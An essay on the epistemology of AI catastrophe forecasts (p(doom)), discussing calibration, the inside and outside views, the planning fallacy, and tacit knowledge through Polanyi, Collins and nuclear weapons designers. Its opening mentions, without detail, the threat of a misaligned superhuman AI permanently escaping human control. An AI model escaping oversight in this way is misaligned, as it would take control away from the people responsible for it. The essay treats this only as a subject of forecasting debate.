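# Whether Tacit Grounds Can Justify a Probability of AI Catastrophe

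## What a probability of AI catastrophe is, and what it means to have no stated reasons for one

A probability of AI catastrophe is a number that expresses how strongly a person believes that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent disaster of comparable size. Researchers, company heads and commentators quote such numbers under the informal name p(doom). Most of these numbers reflect a worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. A system far more capable than people that pursued other aims might permanently escape human control. Some people also count disasters in which humans use AI as a weapon, for instance to design a virus. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists both paths.

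Some people who give a probability of AI catastrophe argue for it at length. Others say it comes from a gut feeling, or from an understanding they cannot put into words. Philosophers call knowledge tacit when a person has and uses it but does not, or cannot, state it. Whether tacit grounds can justify a probability of catastrophe depends partly on how knowledge works in general and partly on how human judgment works.

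The probability of AI catastrophe became a public question in September 2026. On the 8th, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and many of its readers had not seen such estimates before.

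### Credence, calibration and scoring

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in an event is as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing a red ball at random from an urn of 60 red balls and 40 white ones. Textbooks often use a fair bet instead, but that is a poor guide for extinction because no one would survive to collect the winnings. A person's credences must also be consistent with one another. Their credences in an event happening and not happening must add up to 1, and they can't consistently think extinction more probable than "extinction or permanent loss of control", because the second includes the first.

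Many people object that an event which has never happened cannot have a probability. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She points out that tomorrow's chance of rain is based on physics and centuries of records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash on more than 100 years of safety data. Nobody has a comparable record for extinction by AI.

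Shendruk is right that p(doom) is not a frequency, but it is still meaningful as a credence, which describes how strongly a person believes something. People have degrees of belief about one-off events all the time. For example, a jury weighs a single alleged crime, and an insurer sets a premium for the first flight of a new rocket. Her objection still stands as a complaint that the number lacks good support. She quotes the academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think the people who forecast AI extinction have no special knowledge, evidence or models that would make their hunches better than anyone else's. That is a claim about justification, and anyone who cites tacit grounds is denying it.

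Where forecasts are many and outcomes arrive, there is a way to check. A forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often things happen: of the events given 70%, about 70% occur. Calibration alone is cheap, though. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone deciding about an umbrella. Forecasting researchers therefore often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose one forecaster gives rain tomorrow 60% and another gives it 10%:

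- If it rains, they score (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81.
- If it stays dry, they score (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01.

The score also rewards honesty. If your credence is *q* and you announce *p*, your expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* = *q*. Someone who believes 60% but says 90% for effect worsens their expected score from 0.24 to 0.33.

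A single dry day is weak evidence against a forecaster who gave rain a 60% chance, because that forecast gave dry weather a 40% chance. A p(doom) can be checked against only one outcome, which may be decades away, and if that outcome is extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Survival would do little to show whether a p(doom) of 10% was better than one of 60%, because it is only 2.25 times as probable on the first view (90%) as on the second (40%). Strong evidence that a forecaster has good judgment must come from other questions that resolve sooner and more often.

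### How far the published figures spread

The table below gives five dated statements from 2025 and 2026, with figures from about 10% to 70%. Two come from Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on machine learning. Fortune reported one in April 2025, and he gave the other on the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September 2026, which NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) covers. Hubinger's figure was a personal view and not Anthropic's, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, and he added that the risk from present models remains low. The highest figure has the weakest source, a blogger's summary of a podcast. In *The OpenAI Whistleblower*, gcoleman86 attributes it to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

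| Who | When | Figure | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | April 2025 | 10–20% | AI systems take over | Fortune |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade | Financial Express |
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans within a decade | NDTV Profit |
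| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2026 | 70% | Everyone dead, or something close to it | gcoleman86 |

Other people's estimates span almost the whole range. The lists that journalists compiled in September 2026 include 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, and more than 95% from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who has argued for years that the default outcome is extinction. At the other end, Axios quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the same technology as Hinton, calling doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

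Some of this spread reflects disagreement about the world, and some comes from people answering different questions. Amodei's 25% includes bad outcomes in which most people survive, so it does not contradict an extinction estimate of 5%. Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of extinction, yet puts Amodei in the same column as Yudkowsky. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* warns readers to compare such figures with caution because their definitions, conditions and time spans vary.

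Time spans also change as people repeat a figure. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", meaning roughly until 2036. Shendruk quotes him correctly but a few lines later describes a chance that AI destroys humanity by 2030. The summary of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the period as "this decade", although the article itself gives the right one. Both versions cut ten years to about four but keep the 10%, which makes the claim much more extreme than Hubinger's.

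A probability of catastrophe can also depend on conditions. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently. Someone can agree with him and still assign a modest overall probability to catastrophe, if they think people are unlikely to build superintelligence under those conditions. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for the book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, objects to a single p(doom) because two people may both say 80%, one thinking the world cannot prevent catastrophe and the other thinking it can but won't. The page recommends giving several probabilities, each assuming a different response by society. Anyone who receives a single number should therefore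 ask which event it covers, by when, and on what assumption about how people will react. Forecasters can usually answer these questions even if they cannot give reasons for the number.

### Figures without stated reasons

Hinton has been unusually frank about where his figures come from. In April 2025 he called his 10–20% a "wild guess". He told the journalist Nicholas Thompson that there was a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years, adding that "these numbers are all just gut feelings", according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*. He told CNN that the same goes for anybody who estimates such probabilities. On *Newsnight* he called 10% not unreasonable but said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

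Hinton does state reasons for worrying. He told the BBC that humanity has never made beings that may soon be smarter than itself, and that a capable enough system could do enormous damage merely by talking to people. He also thinks it "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, as NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports. These considerations count against a very low number, but they do not favor 10% over 5% or 30%. Hinton does not explain how he gets from the arguments to the figure. Many people who can talk for hours about AI risk likewise give reasons for concern but not for their particular number.

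The figure may never have been meant to be relied on heavily. In Vienna in October 2026, Hinton explained that it conveys a serious possibility of extinction and also that people will probably be fine if they do the right thing, according to News.at's German-language report *Nobelpreisträger Hinton*. Axios similarly observes that at AI companies, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. A number used this way works like the word "serious", and it becomes a problem when someone else puts it into a calculation as if it were a measured quantity.

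Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the future into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios by how hard alignment proves to be. When readers asked how likely the company thought each scenario was, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, declined to give an official answer. He thought staff views averaged out to something close to "a uniform prior over possibilities", an even spread of credence before any evidence comes in, because plausible stories and intuitions pointed in many directions and there was no real empirical evidence yet. An even spread gives the pessimistic scenario a probability of about a third, which he called terrifying.

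That third is the probability of the pessimistic scenario, in which alignment is close to impossible, rather than a p(doom). People could still avoid a catastrophe in that scenario if they recognised the problem and stopped. The figure also depends on how the possibilities are divided. If the optimistic scenario were split in two and credence spread evenly again, the pessimistic share would fall to a quarter without anyone having learned anything. The comment is also more than three years old and reflects how little people thought they knew in 2023, and Olah stressed that opinions inside the company varied widely.

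The same issue applies to LeCun's low estimate. He says that any guess about doom is a wild one, but he still ranks it well below nuclear war. If a lack of stated grounds counts against Hinton's 10%, it counts equally against a confident low figure that rests on a feeling that doom is far-fetched.

Yudkowsky's position is bolder than any of these because he claims to have knowledge, which Hinton disclaims and Olah reported to be absent. In dialogues that MIRI published from late 2021, he said he understood something about powerful minds that he had great difficulty explaining to other capable people. Anyone who dismisses his probability as a guess still has to address that claim.

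Some people do publish their grounds. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) explains why his figure rose from 3.38% in just over a year. Two decimal places are hard to justify, but a reader who disagrees can dispute his reasons one at a time. If someone reports just a gut feeling, a reader can only dispute the conclusion or criticize the person.

### May the forecaster hold the number, and may anyone else rely on it?

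People who argue about unexplained probabilities often confuse two questions. One is whether the forecaster is justified in holding the probability. The other is whether someone who lacks whatever grounds the forecaster has is justified in relying on it.

A person can be justified in a belief without others having good reason to trust it, and the reverse is also possible. A woman who remembers locking her front door is justified in believing that she did, even if she has no evidence to show a neighbour who knows she is forgetful. In the opposite case, an office has tracked an employee's sales predictions for years without telling her and found them excellent. Her colleagues have good reason to trust her next prediction, while she may think she is only guessing.

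With AI, most people face the second question. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, for example, explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he agreed to join the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He had noticed that many very intelligent people disagreed with his lack of alarm, and that they had thought about the subject much more than he had. He mentions that in some circles a 30% chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme position. He also notes that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania looks at survey answers that span almost the whole scale and asks what a non-expert should do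 with them.

In the simplest version of the problem, a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe but cannot say why. A listener who has thought about the question for a while gives 10%. They mean the same event over the same period, and both have allowed for whatever society may do to prevent it, so confusion about definitions doesn't explain the gap. The listener could stay at 10%, move to 60%, settle somewhere in between, or refuse to move until the forecaster publishes some reasons. The forecaster must also decide whether to keep believing 60% after finding that they can't give reasons for it.

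## What forecasters mean when they cite their "inside view"

A forecaster who cannot explain a 60% chance of catastrophe may still attribute it to their "inside view". The phrase has several meanings. Psychologists introduced it to describe a mistake people make when planning. AI safety researchers often use it approvingly for a person's own model of AI, held without deferring to others. Some people use it for a hunch. A listener has to know which meaning applies before deciding whether the number deserves any weight.

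### The inside view as a mistake

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the distinction in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), before it had its present name. They separated singular information, which concerns the case at hand, from distributional information, which concerns how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, singular information includes the author, style and plot, and distributional information includes how many copies novels usually sell. A forecaster who takes what they called the internal approach works from the details of the case, while one who takes the external approach treats it as one of many.

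Kahneman and Tversky argued that the internal approach makes plans look too easy. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, no one strikes and the weather is good. Each problem is unlikely, but a project that faces ten independent hazards, each with a 10% chance of occurring, has only a 35% chance of avoiding them all. People who picture the steps of a plan rarely allow for this, so they expect to finish early even when they know that similar projects ran late. Kahneman and Tversky named this the planning fallacy.

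Kahneman had made the mistake himself. In 1976 he was on a team writing a curriculum on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. About a year in, he asked everyone how many months a complete draft would take, and the guesses ran from 18 to 30. He asked the team's expert in curriculum development how long similar teams had taken from the same point. The expert replied that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished about eight years later. *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reprints the story from *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), in which Kahneman and the strategy researcher Dan Lovallo traced over-optimistic forecasts to the "inside view".

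The expert knew about the other teams when he made his own guess but apparently did not use that knowledge. Kahneman admitted in a later retelling in McKinsey Quarterly that the expert's survey from memory fell short of scientific standards. It was still far more accurate than the guesses.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) measured the bias in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* by asking students who were finishing honours theses when they would submit. The 33 students in the comparison predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Fewer than a third of the whole group finished by their best-guess date, and fewer than half finished by the date they gave on the assumption that everything went as badly as possible. According to *Backward planning*, later researchers found the same bias in personal, academic and work tasks.

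In another study, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. On average 74% of their thoughts concerned the future, mostly their plans, and only 7% concerned relevant past experience. When they explained why earlier projects had run late, they gave more external and temporary causes for their own delays than for a friend's.

The students' predictions were still informative, since those who predicted later thesis dates tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77. In a further experiment, some students had to connect their past experience to a new computer assignment before predicting when they would finish it. This removed the optimistic bias but didn't make the predictions more accurate. These students missed by an average of 1.9 days, against 1.8 for students without the prompt, because they now guessed too late about as often as too early. A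 person using the inside view can therefore rank cases well but misjudge the overall level. A p(doom) concerns a single case, so there is nothing to rank and only the level matters.

Kahneman and Tversky thought that most forecasts inevitably rely partly on intuition, and that the intuitions of knowledgeable people contain useful information. They proposed moving an intuitive estimate toward the average for similar cases, by an amount that depends on how well such intuitions predict outcomes.

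Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its kind average 4,000. The publisher believes they could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky convert this into an accuracy score of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. If the publisher could pick the better seller only 60% of the time, the score would be 0.2 and the forecast 5,600. Kahneman and Tversky had not systematically tested the procedure, but it shows that deciding how much to trust an intuitive estimate requires an average for similar cases and a measure of the forecaster's accuracy.

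### The 2008 debate

Yudkowsky at first recommended the psychologists' advice. In *Planning Fallacy* he told people whose project broadly resembles earlier ones to ask how long those took, and to ignore the special reasons the new one should go faster. He later defended a kind of inside view about AI. In November 2008 he and the economist Robin Hanson argued, in *Friendliness Factors* and the blog posts that followed it, about whether a single AI might suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

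Hanson looked for a pattern in history and counted about four times when growth sped up sharply with little warning: the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From their timing he concluded that another jump was perhaps overdue, and that the world economy might then double in somewhere between a week and a month.

Yudkowsky replied in "The Weak Inside View". He accepted that the outside view, which relies on past results, beats detailed visualisation when a problem comes from "a barrel of causally similar problems" and planners tend to be optimistic. He used "strong inside view" for cases where people understand every part of a problem precisely enough to calculate an outcome nobody has seen before, as engineers did for the first moon rocket. In his view, AI fitted neither description because it would change the causes that had produced the historical pattern, and anyone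 who applied an outside view would end up arguing about which past cases counted as similar. He thought the best remaining method was a weak inside view, which means picturing the causal process and drawing loose, qualitative conclusions only where the arguments are lopsided.

Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power, which depended on engineers who think at human speed. If better-designed minds running a million times faster took over their work, he would confidently predict faster progress, but he declined to say how much faster.

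Kahneman and Tversky wrote that some problems are essentially unique and leave an expert with only the facts of the case. One of their examples, in 1977, was predicting when an effective cure for leukemia would be found. But they also warned that detailed knowledge of a case and intense involvement in it make people overlook similar cases. AI researchers usually have both, so their impression that AI is unprecedented may be right but needs checking.

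Kahneman and Tversky also found that people who have only the facts of the case tend to be overconfident. When people gave a range they were 98% sure contained an unknown quantity, the true value typically fell outside it more than 25% of the time, and people seemed to be more overconfident the less they knew about the subject. So if AI has no precedent, that is a reason to distrust extreme probabilities of catastrophe, whether high or low.

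Yudkowsky also acknowledged that he could hardly think of a historical case in which the weak inside view had clashed with simple extrapolation, so he had no record of which method tends to be more accurate. Hanson put the chance that his own pattern would not continue at 25% to 50%. He mainly objected that Yudkowsky relied on his own concepts, which few others had adopted or tested on varied events, and he asked to see the analysis. Thirteen years later, in the MIRI dialogues, Yudkowsky was still struggling to convey his understanding to other researchers.

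A weak inside view, as Yudkowsky describes it, cannot produce an exact p(doom). It might make someone confident that catastrophe is the likely result of building superintelligence with current methods, but it gives them little reason to choose 60% over 50% or 75%.

### How the meaning spread

In AI safety, "inside view" came to mean independent thinking. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, asking them about the probability of an existential catastrophe, among other things. McLean asked them to answer from their own model of the world and avoid deferring to other people, "their inside view so to speak". When McLean asked about the field's mistakes, one common answer was too little independent thought.

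Independent answers are useful. If ten researchers all move their estimates toward the same respected colleague's, their ten numbers may contain little more information than the colleague's alone. But an independent answer can still be a wild guess.

Reference pages now list several meanings of "inside view". *Inside vs. outside view*, on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, gives the psychologists' definition first. It then adds two other contrasts, one between reasoning alone and taking other people's conclusions into account, and one between first-person and third-person perspectives. LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View* also notes that the meaning may have expanded.

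In 2021 Kokotajlo, the forecaster with the 70% estimate, proposed that people stop using the terms "inside view" and "outside view". He had heard people use "inside view" to mean a detailed causal model, any model at all, expertise in a relevant subject, the opinions of a few trusted people, or an intuition that came from imagining something in detail. People also used it for a trend if they had an argument for extrapolating that trend rather than another. They used "outside view" just as loosely, for statistics about similar cases, surveys of experts, intuitive corrections for bias, and a sense that a claim sounds too much like science fiction. His lists of uses for the two terms both included the same well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive.

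Kokotajlo guessed that only about a fifth of the people who said "outside view" were using a class of similar past cases. Research supports that method, and he thought others were relying on its good reputation to support their hunches. He wanted people to name the method they had used, and to say "wild guess" if they had made one.

Yudkowsky doubted that this would help, because people would just start calling their hunches "reference class forecasting". He argued that in the experiments that favor outside views, the new case came from "the same bag" as the old ones, as when you predict how late you will get this year's Christmas presents from how late you were in previous years. Under the test he suggested, a forecaster is drawing an analogy if the new case differs from the past examples more than they differ from one another.

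Some people who replied wanted to keep the terms. One reported that speakers usually make clear which trend or survey they mean, and suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". Another replied to Yudkowsky that even the Christmas forecast requires judging that this year resembles earlier ones, though that judgment is easy.

The reply in defense of outside views gave a good example of a useful loose comparison. Some people had argued that AI reached the intelligence of an insect around when computers reached an insect's computing power, so human-level AI should arrive around when computers match the computing power of the human brain. But earlier writers had thought much weaker systems were already as intelligent as insects. In 1998, the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought AI had reached that level in the 1970s. This history does not refute the new argument, but it shows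 that experts can easily form such an impression too early.

Yudkowsky's test is therefore a matter of degree. Loose comparisons can still be useful as warnings, but they are a weak basis for a particular probability.

### Whether the evidence for outside views applies to AI catastrophe

An outside view works best with many close precedents. *Looking Outside*, in strategy+business, describes how an analyst checked the passenger forecast for a planned rail line by finding 62 comparable rail projects. In 53 of them, planners had significantly overestimated demand. That record gives an investor good reason to doubt the next forecast, even without finding an error in it.

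Nobody has a similar list for AI catastrophe, and the available comparisons point in different directions. If AI is one more new technology, the probability looks low, because no technology has yet wiped out humanity. If it is more like the arrival of a more capable species, the probability looks much higher, because humans have driven many other species to extinction. The many failed prophecies of the end of the world show that people often make such prophecies on poor grounds, but we could never have observed a successful one, because nobody would have survived it. The answer depends largely on which comparison a forecaster picks, and they have to pick it by judgment.

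Kahneman and Tversky's correction does not solve this problem. It needs an average for similar cases and a measure of how accurate the forecaster's intuitions are. For AI catastrophe, the average depends on a disputed choice of similar cases, and the forecaster has no track record on such questions.

The planning research applies more directly to particular steps on the way to a catastrophe. Projects with a schedule usually run late, including plans to solve alignment before AI becomes dangerous, which is a reason to raise the probability of catastrophe. But companies' plans to build superintelligence by a certain date may also run late. That would give alignment researchers more time, which is a reason to lower the probability, so the planning fallacy doesn't favor either side overall.

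The research on outside views therefore cannot show that a forecaster's 60% is too high. But the forecaster cannot defend the 60% by saying that AI has no precedent, because that only explains why they had to rely on their own judgment. They still need to say what that judgment consists of. The table lists some common answers and the kind of evidence that would support each.

| What the forecaster says | What it may mean | What would support it |
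|---|---|---|
| "My model implies it" | A causal model of how AI systems would escape human control | A description of the mechanism that others can check, and correct predictions that rival models got wrong |
| "We are heading that way" | A trend, with an argument for choosing that trend | Data over a long period, and reasons to expect the causes of the trend to persist |
| "The people who understand this best are worried" | Deference to a few people | Those people's record on related questions, and evidence that they reached their views separately |
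| "I can see exactly how it would happen" | Vivid imagining | Equally careful attempts to imagine AI going well, and earlier scenarios by the same person that came true |
| "It just seems likely to me" | Raw intuition | Many earlier judgments of the same kind that turned out to be right |

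## Kinds of tacit knowledge, and which could support a probability

Someone who says "it just seems likely to me" may be reporting a hunch or claiming to know something about AI that they can't put into words. People do have knowledge they can't state, but it comes in several kinds, and the most famous example, riding a bicycle, has little in common with estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

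### Polanyi's account

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. Polanyi pointed out in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that cyclists know how to keep their balance but can't explain how. They may even be completely wrong about how they do it and still ride well.

Polanyi's explanation is that we know some things by attending to them, which he called focal awareness, and others only by relying on them while we attend to something else, which he called subsidiary awareness. A cyclist attends to riding and relies on many small muscle movements. Someone who recognises a friend attends to the face and relies on features they could not list. In Polanyi's sense, knowledge is tacit to the extent that we can't say which details we are relying on. Attending to those details can disrupt a skill, and it can make a word lose its meaning, as happens if you repeat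 "table" twenty times while listening to the sound.

You can tell a friend from millions of other people at a glance, even though almost any description you could give of your friend would fit them too. Polanyi's example was Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Fuchs hesitated to identify his suspected accomplice, a man called Gold, from photographs, and recognised him only after seeing a film of him walking.

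An experiment that Polanyi cites comes closer to forecasting. The psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of the syllables with an electric shock. People came to expect a shock when they saw those syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked which they were. They had tacit knowledge about what would happen next, so such knowledge isn't confined to physical skills, although they gained it by receiving the shocks.

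Polanyi thought tacit knowledge could be made partly explicit, though never completely. Motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill, and once people in experiments like this one knew which syllables to look for, they could easily see them. He also held that all knowledge has a tacit part, because a written statement means nothing until someone understands it, and understanding is tacit. If so, even a forecaster who publishes every premise depends partly on tacit knowledge. Since every forecast, good or bad, then has a tacit element, that element by itself is not evidence for or against a probability. Polanyi knew that conviction does not guarantee truth. *Rethinking Polanyi's Concept of Tacit Knowledge* (Ray, 2009) quotes him as wanting to hold firmly to what he believed even though it might be false.

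The philosopher Tim Thornton doubts that recognition always depends on clues we are unaware of. His *Tacit knowledge second stab* (2020) gives the example of someone who recognises their own raincoat by the look of its sleeve and shoulder. They may be attending to those features and only lack the words for them. They can still point and say "like this", though only to a person who knows what to look for. If Thornton is right, a forecaster who can't state general reasons may still be able to point to examples, such as a particular experiment or a plan that looks wrong to them.

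### Collins's three kinds and the laser

The sociologist Harry Collins thought that people were using Polanyi's term for three different things. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, separates them:

- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort, but haven't.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is what our bodies and brains can do without our being able to describe how, such as balancing on a bicycle.
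- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living in that society. The rules of a language are one example, and the sense of how to ride a bicycle through traffic is another.

In an earlier study, *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins looked at what happens when scientists try to pass on a skill in writing. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced a new kind of gas laser in 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he later visited the five North American laboratories that had helped them. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or had exchanged staff with it.

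Even visitors often failed at first, because the people who had built the lasers did not know which features mattered. One laser worked because of an electrical property of its transformer that people thought insignificant at the time. A scientist noticed this only because he had built such lasers before. Another laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be extremely precise. One group tried to follow the equations and could not make the electrodes. A second group filed them roughly to shape, a third used aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. One builder told Collins he had four theories of how the device worked, which contradicted each other.

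The competing laboratories also held things back. Some scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, and one said he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Collins did not claim that building the laser from publications was impossible. A later article even included part numbers, but one team began by phoning its authors.

Much of what the laser builders failed to pass on was therefore relational. For example, anyone who had noticed that the transformer mattered could have written that down. Other parts may have been harder to put into words. In a review of the 2010 book, Taber (2013) counts craft knowledge as collective if laboratories share it only by exchanging staff.

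Collins's later work gives some support to forecasters who struggle to convey what they know. Russian scientists measured a property of sapphire called its quality factor, and Western laboratories did not repeat the measurement until 1999, about 20 years later. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge that had not reached the Western laboratories. Anyone who had rejected the Russian result because outsiders could not reproduce it would have been wrong. But in both cases people could eventually settle who was right, by checking whether the laser worked or by repeating the measurement.

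### Skills and claims about the world

The main objection to citing Polanyi in defense of a probability of AI catastrophe is that having a skill you can't explain, such as riding a bicycle or building a laser, does not show that you have factual knowledge you can't explain. "There is a 60% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe" is a claim about the world rather than a skill.

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew the distinction in 1945, arguing that knowing how to do something is not a matter of knowing that certain statements are true. If every intelligent act had to begin with considering a rule, then considering that rule, which can itself be done well or badly, would require a further rule, and so on forever. Ryle concluded that some intelligence must lie in the act itself.

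Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. In their view, if you know how to ride a bicycle, you know that a certain way of riding is a way for you to ride. You know this fact practically, which is why you may be unable to describe it. They escape the regress by denying that people must consider a fact before using it. For example, you can use your knowledge that turning the knob opens the door simply by turning it.

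If Ryle is right, a forecaster's skill need not consist of hidden facts. Even a very good forecaster might have no answer to "what do you know that I don't?", and the listener would have to look at past performance. If Stanley and Williamson are right, skilled forecasters do know facts, so tacit knowledge can be factual, but those facts are about how to do something, such as weigh evidence. On either view, having a skill does not by itself amount to knowing that a catastrophe has a 60% chance of happening.

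A skill can still produce judgments about the world. Polanyi compared bicycle riding with medical diagnosis, and noted that a doctor identifies the presence of a disease and not merely its appearance. "This patient has pneumonia" is such a judgment, and so is the verdict of someone who can tell the sex of a day-old chick at a glance. The objection therefore fails against skills of recognition, but these skills concern something in front of the person. An AI forecaster might likewise recognise that a proposed safety method resembles methods that fail. However, the probability of catastrophe also depends on what other researchers invent, how quickly companies build more capable systems and how governments respond, and no single skill of recognition covers all of that.

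### People can be wrong about their own reasons

Tacit knowledge lets people judge well without knowing why, but people can also be mistaken about why they made a judgment. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their own higher mental processes. People sometimes don't notice what influenced them, their own response, or the connection between the two. Nisbett and Wilson argued that when people explain their judgments, they infer a plausible cause, much as an outsider would.

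Other psychologists disputed how far this goes. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1984 that what people say about their thinking can be valuable evidence about it. Johansson, Hall and colleagues, in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), called Nisbett and Wilson's article perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but noted that no experimental research program was continuing its work. Even the modest version of the article's claim, that people are sometimes wrong about what caused their judgments, matters here.

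The contrast between forecasters who give reasons and those who don't is weaker than it seems, because a forecaster who lists five reasons for 60% may have reached the figure some other way and found the reasons afterwards. The reasons are still useful, since a listener can check whether they are true and how strongly they support the figure.

But a forecaster who says "my number comes from a deep understanding of AI" is also making a claim about what caused a judgment, and may be wrong about that too. The number might come from their colleagues' mood or a vivid story they read years ago. The people in the shock experiment knew when to expect a shock but were wrong about which syllables had led them to expect it. A forecaster's sincere belief that their intuition comes from expertise is weak evidence that it does.

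### Nuclear weapons designers

The closest studied parallel to tacit expertise about AI catastrophe may be nuclear weapons design. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argued that if everyone stopped designing these weapons, the skill would die out with the designers, and later generations would have to reinvent much of it. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) reprints the study.

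By the 1980s designers used computer programs of up to a million lines. One designer told the interviewers that the programs accounted for 95% of the physics at best, and sometimes only 50%. Designers considered a prediction pretty good if the energy of the explosion came within 25% of it. They filled the gaps with judgment, which included a feel for what would work and which parts of a program to trust. New designers took about five years to become useful. One designer tried to write down everything he knew in a classified textbook but gave up because the knowledge was "too dynamic".

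Attempts to copy the bomb support the designers' account. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of the first American plutonium bomb, but Soviet scientists still took four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the original project. The British had more than twenty people who had worked on the American project, yet they took five years and produced a different design. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that these times are imperfect evidence, because both countries also had to produce the plutonium. Many designers also opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a motive to stress that their judgment needed testing. But the minority of laboratory staff who favored a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge played a part.

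The designers had nuclear tests, which AI forecasters lack. A test usually settled whether a bomb had failed, even if the designers disagreed about why. The new Livermore laboratory had full access to the written records of Los Alamos, the first weapons laboratory, but the first two devices it tested, in 1953, were embarrassing failures. The first left its tower standing. The designers' confidence also depended on regular testing. During a voluntary pause in tests that began in 1958, they relied more on their computer programs and came to trust them more. One recalled that the young designers "really believe" their calculations once the older ones have left. AI forecasters are permanently in the position of designers during that pause, at least for the catastrophe itself, so if they grow more confident, that does not show that they have become more accurate.

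Even test results had limits. One designer explained that several models could fit the same results, and that any of them might be completely wrong in other conditions, without anyone knowing which conditions those were. A forecaster whose model of AI fits every system so far has the same problem when predicting how far more capable systems will behave.

Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore designer, argued publicly that the judgment of experienced designers, along with remanufacturing, could keep nuclear weapons reliable without further tests. The laboratory disagreed, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?* But those designers had developed their judgment through earlier tests.

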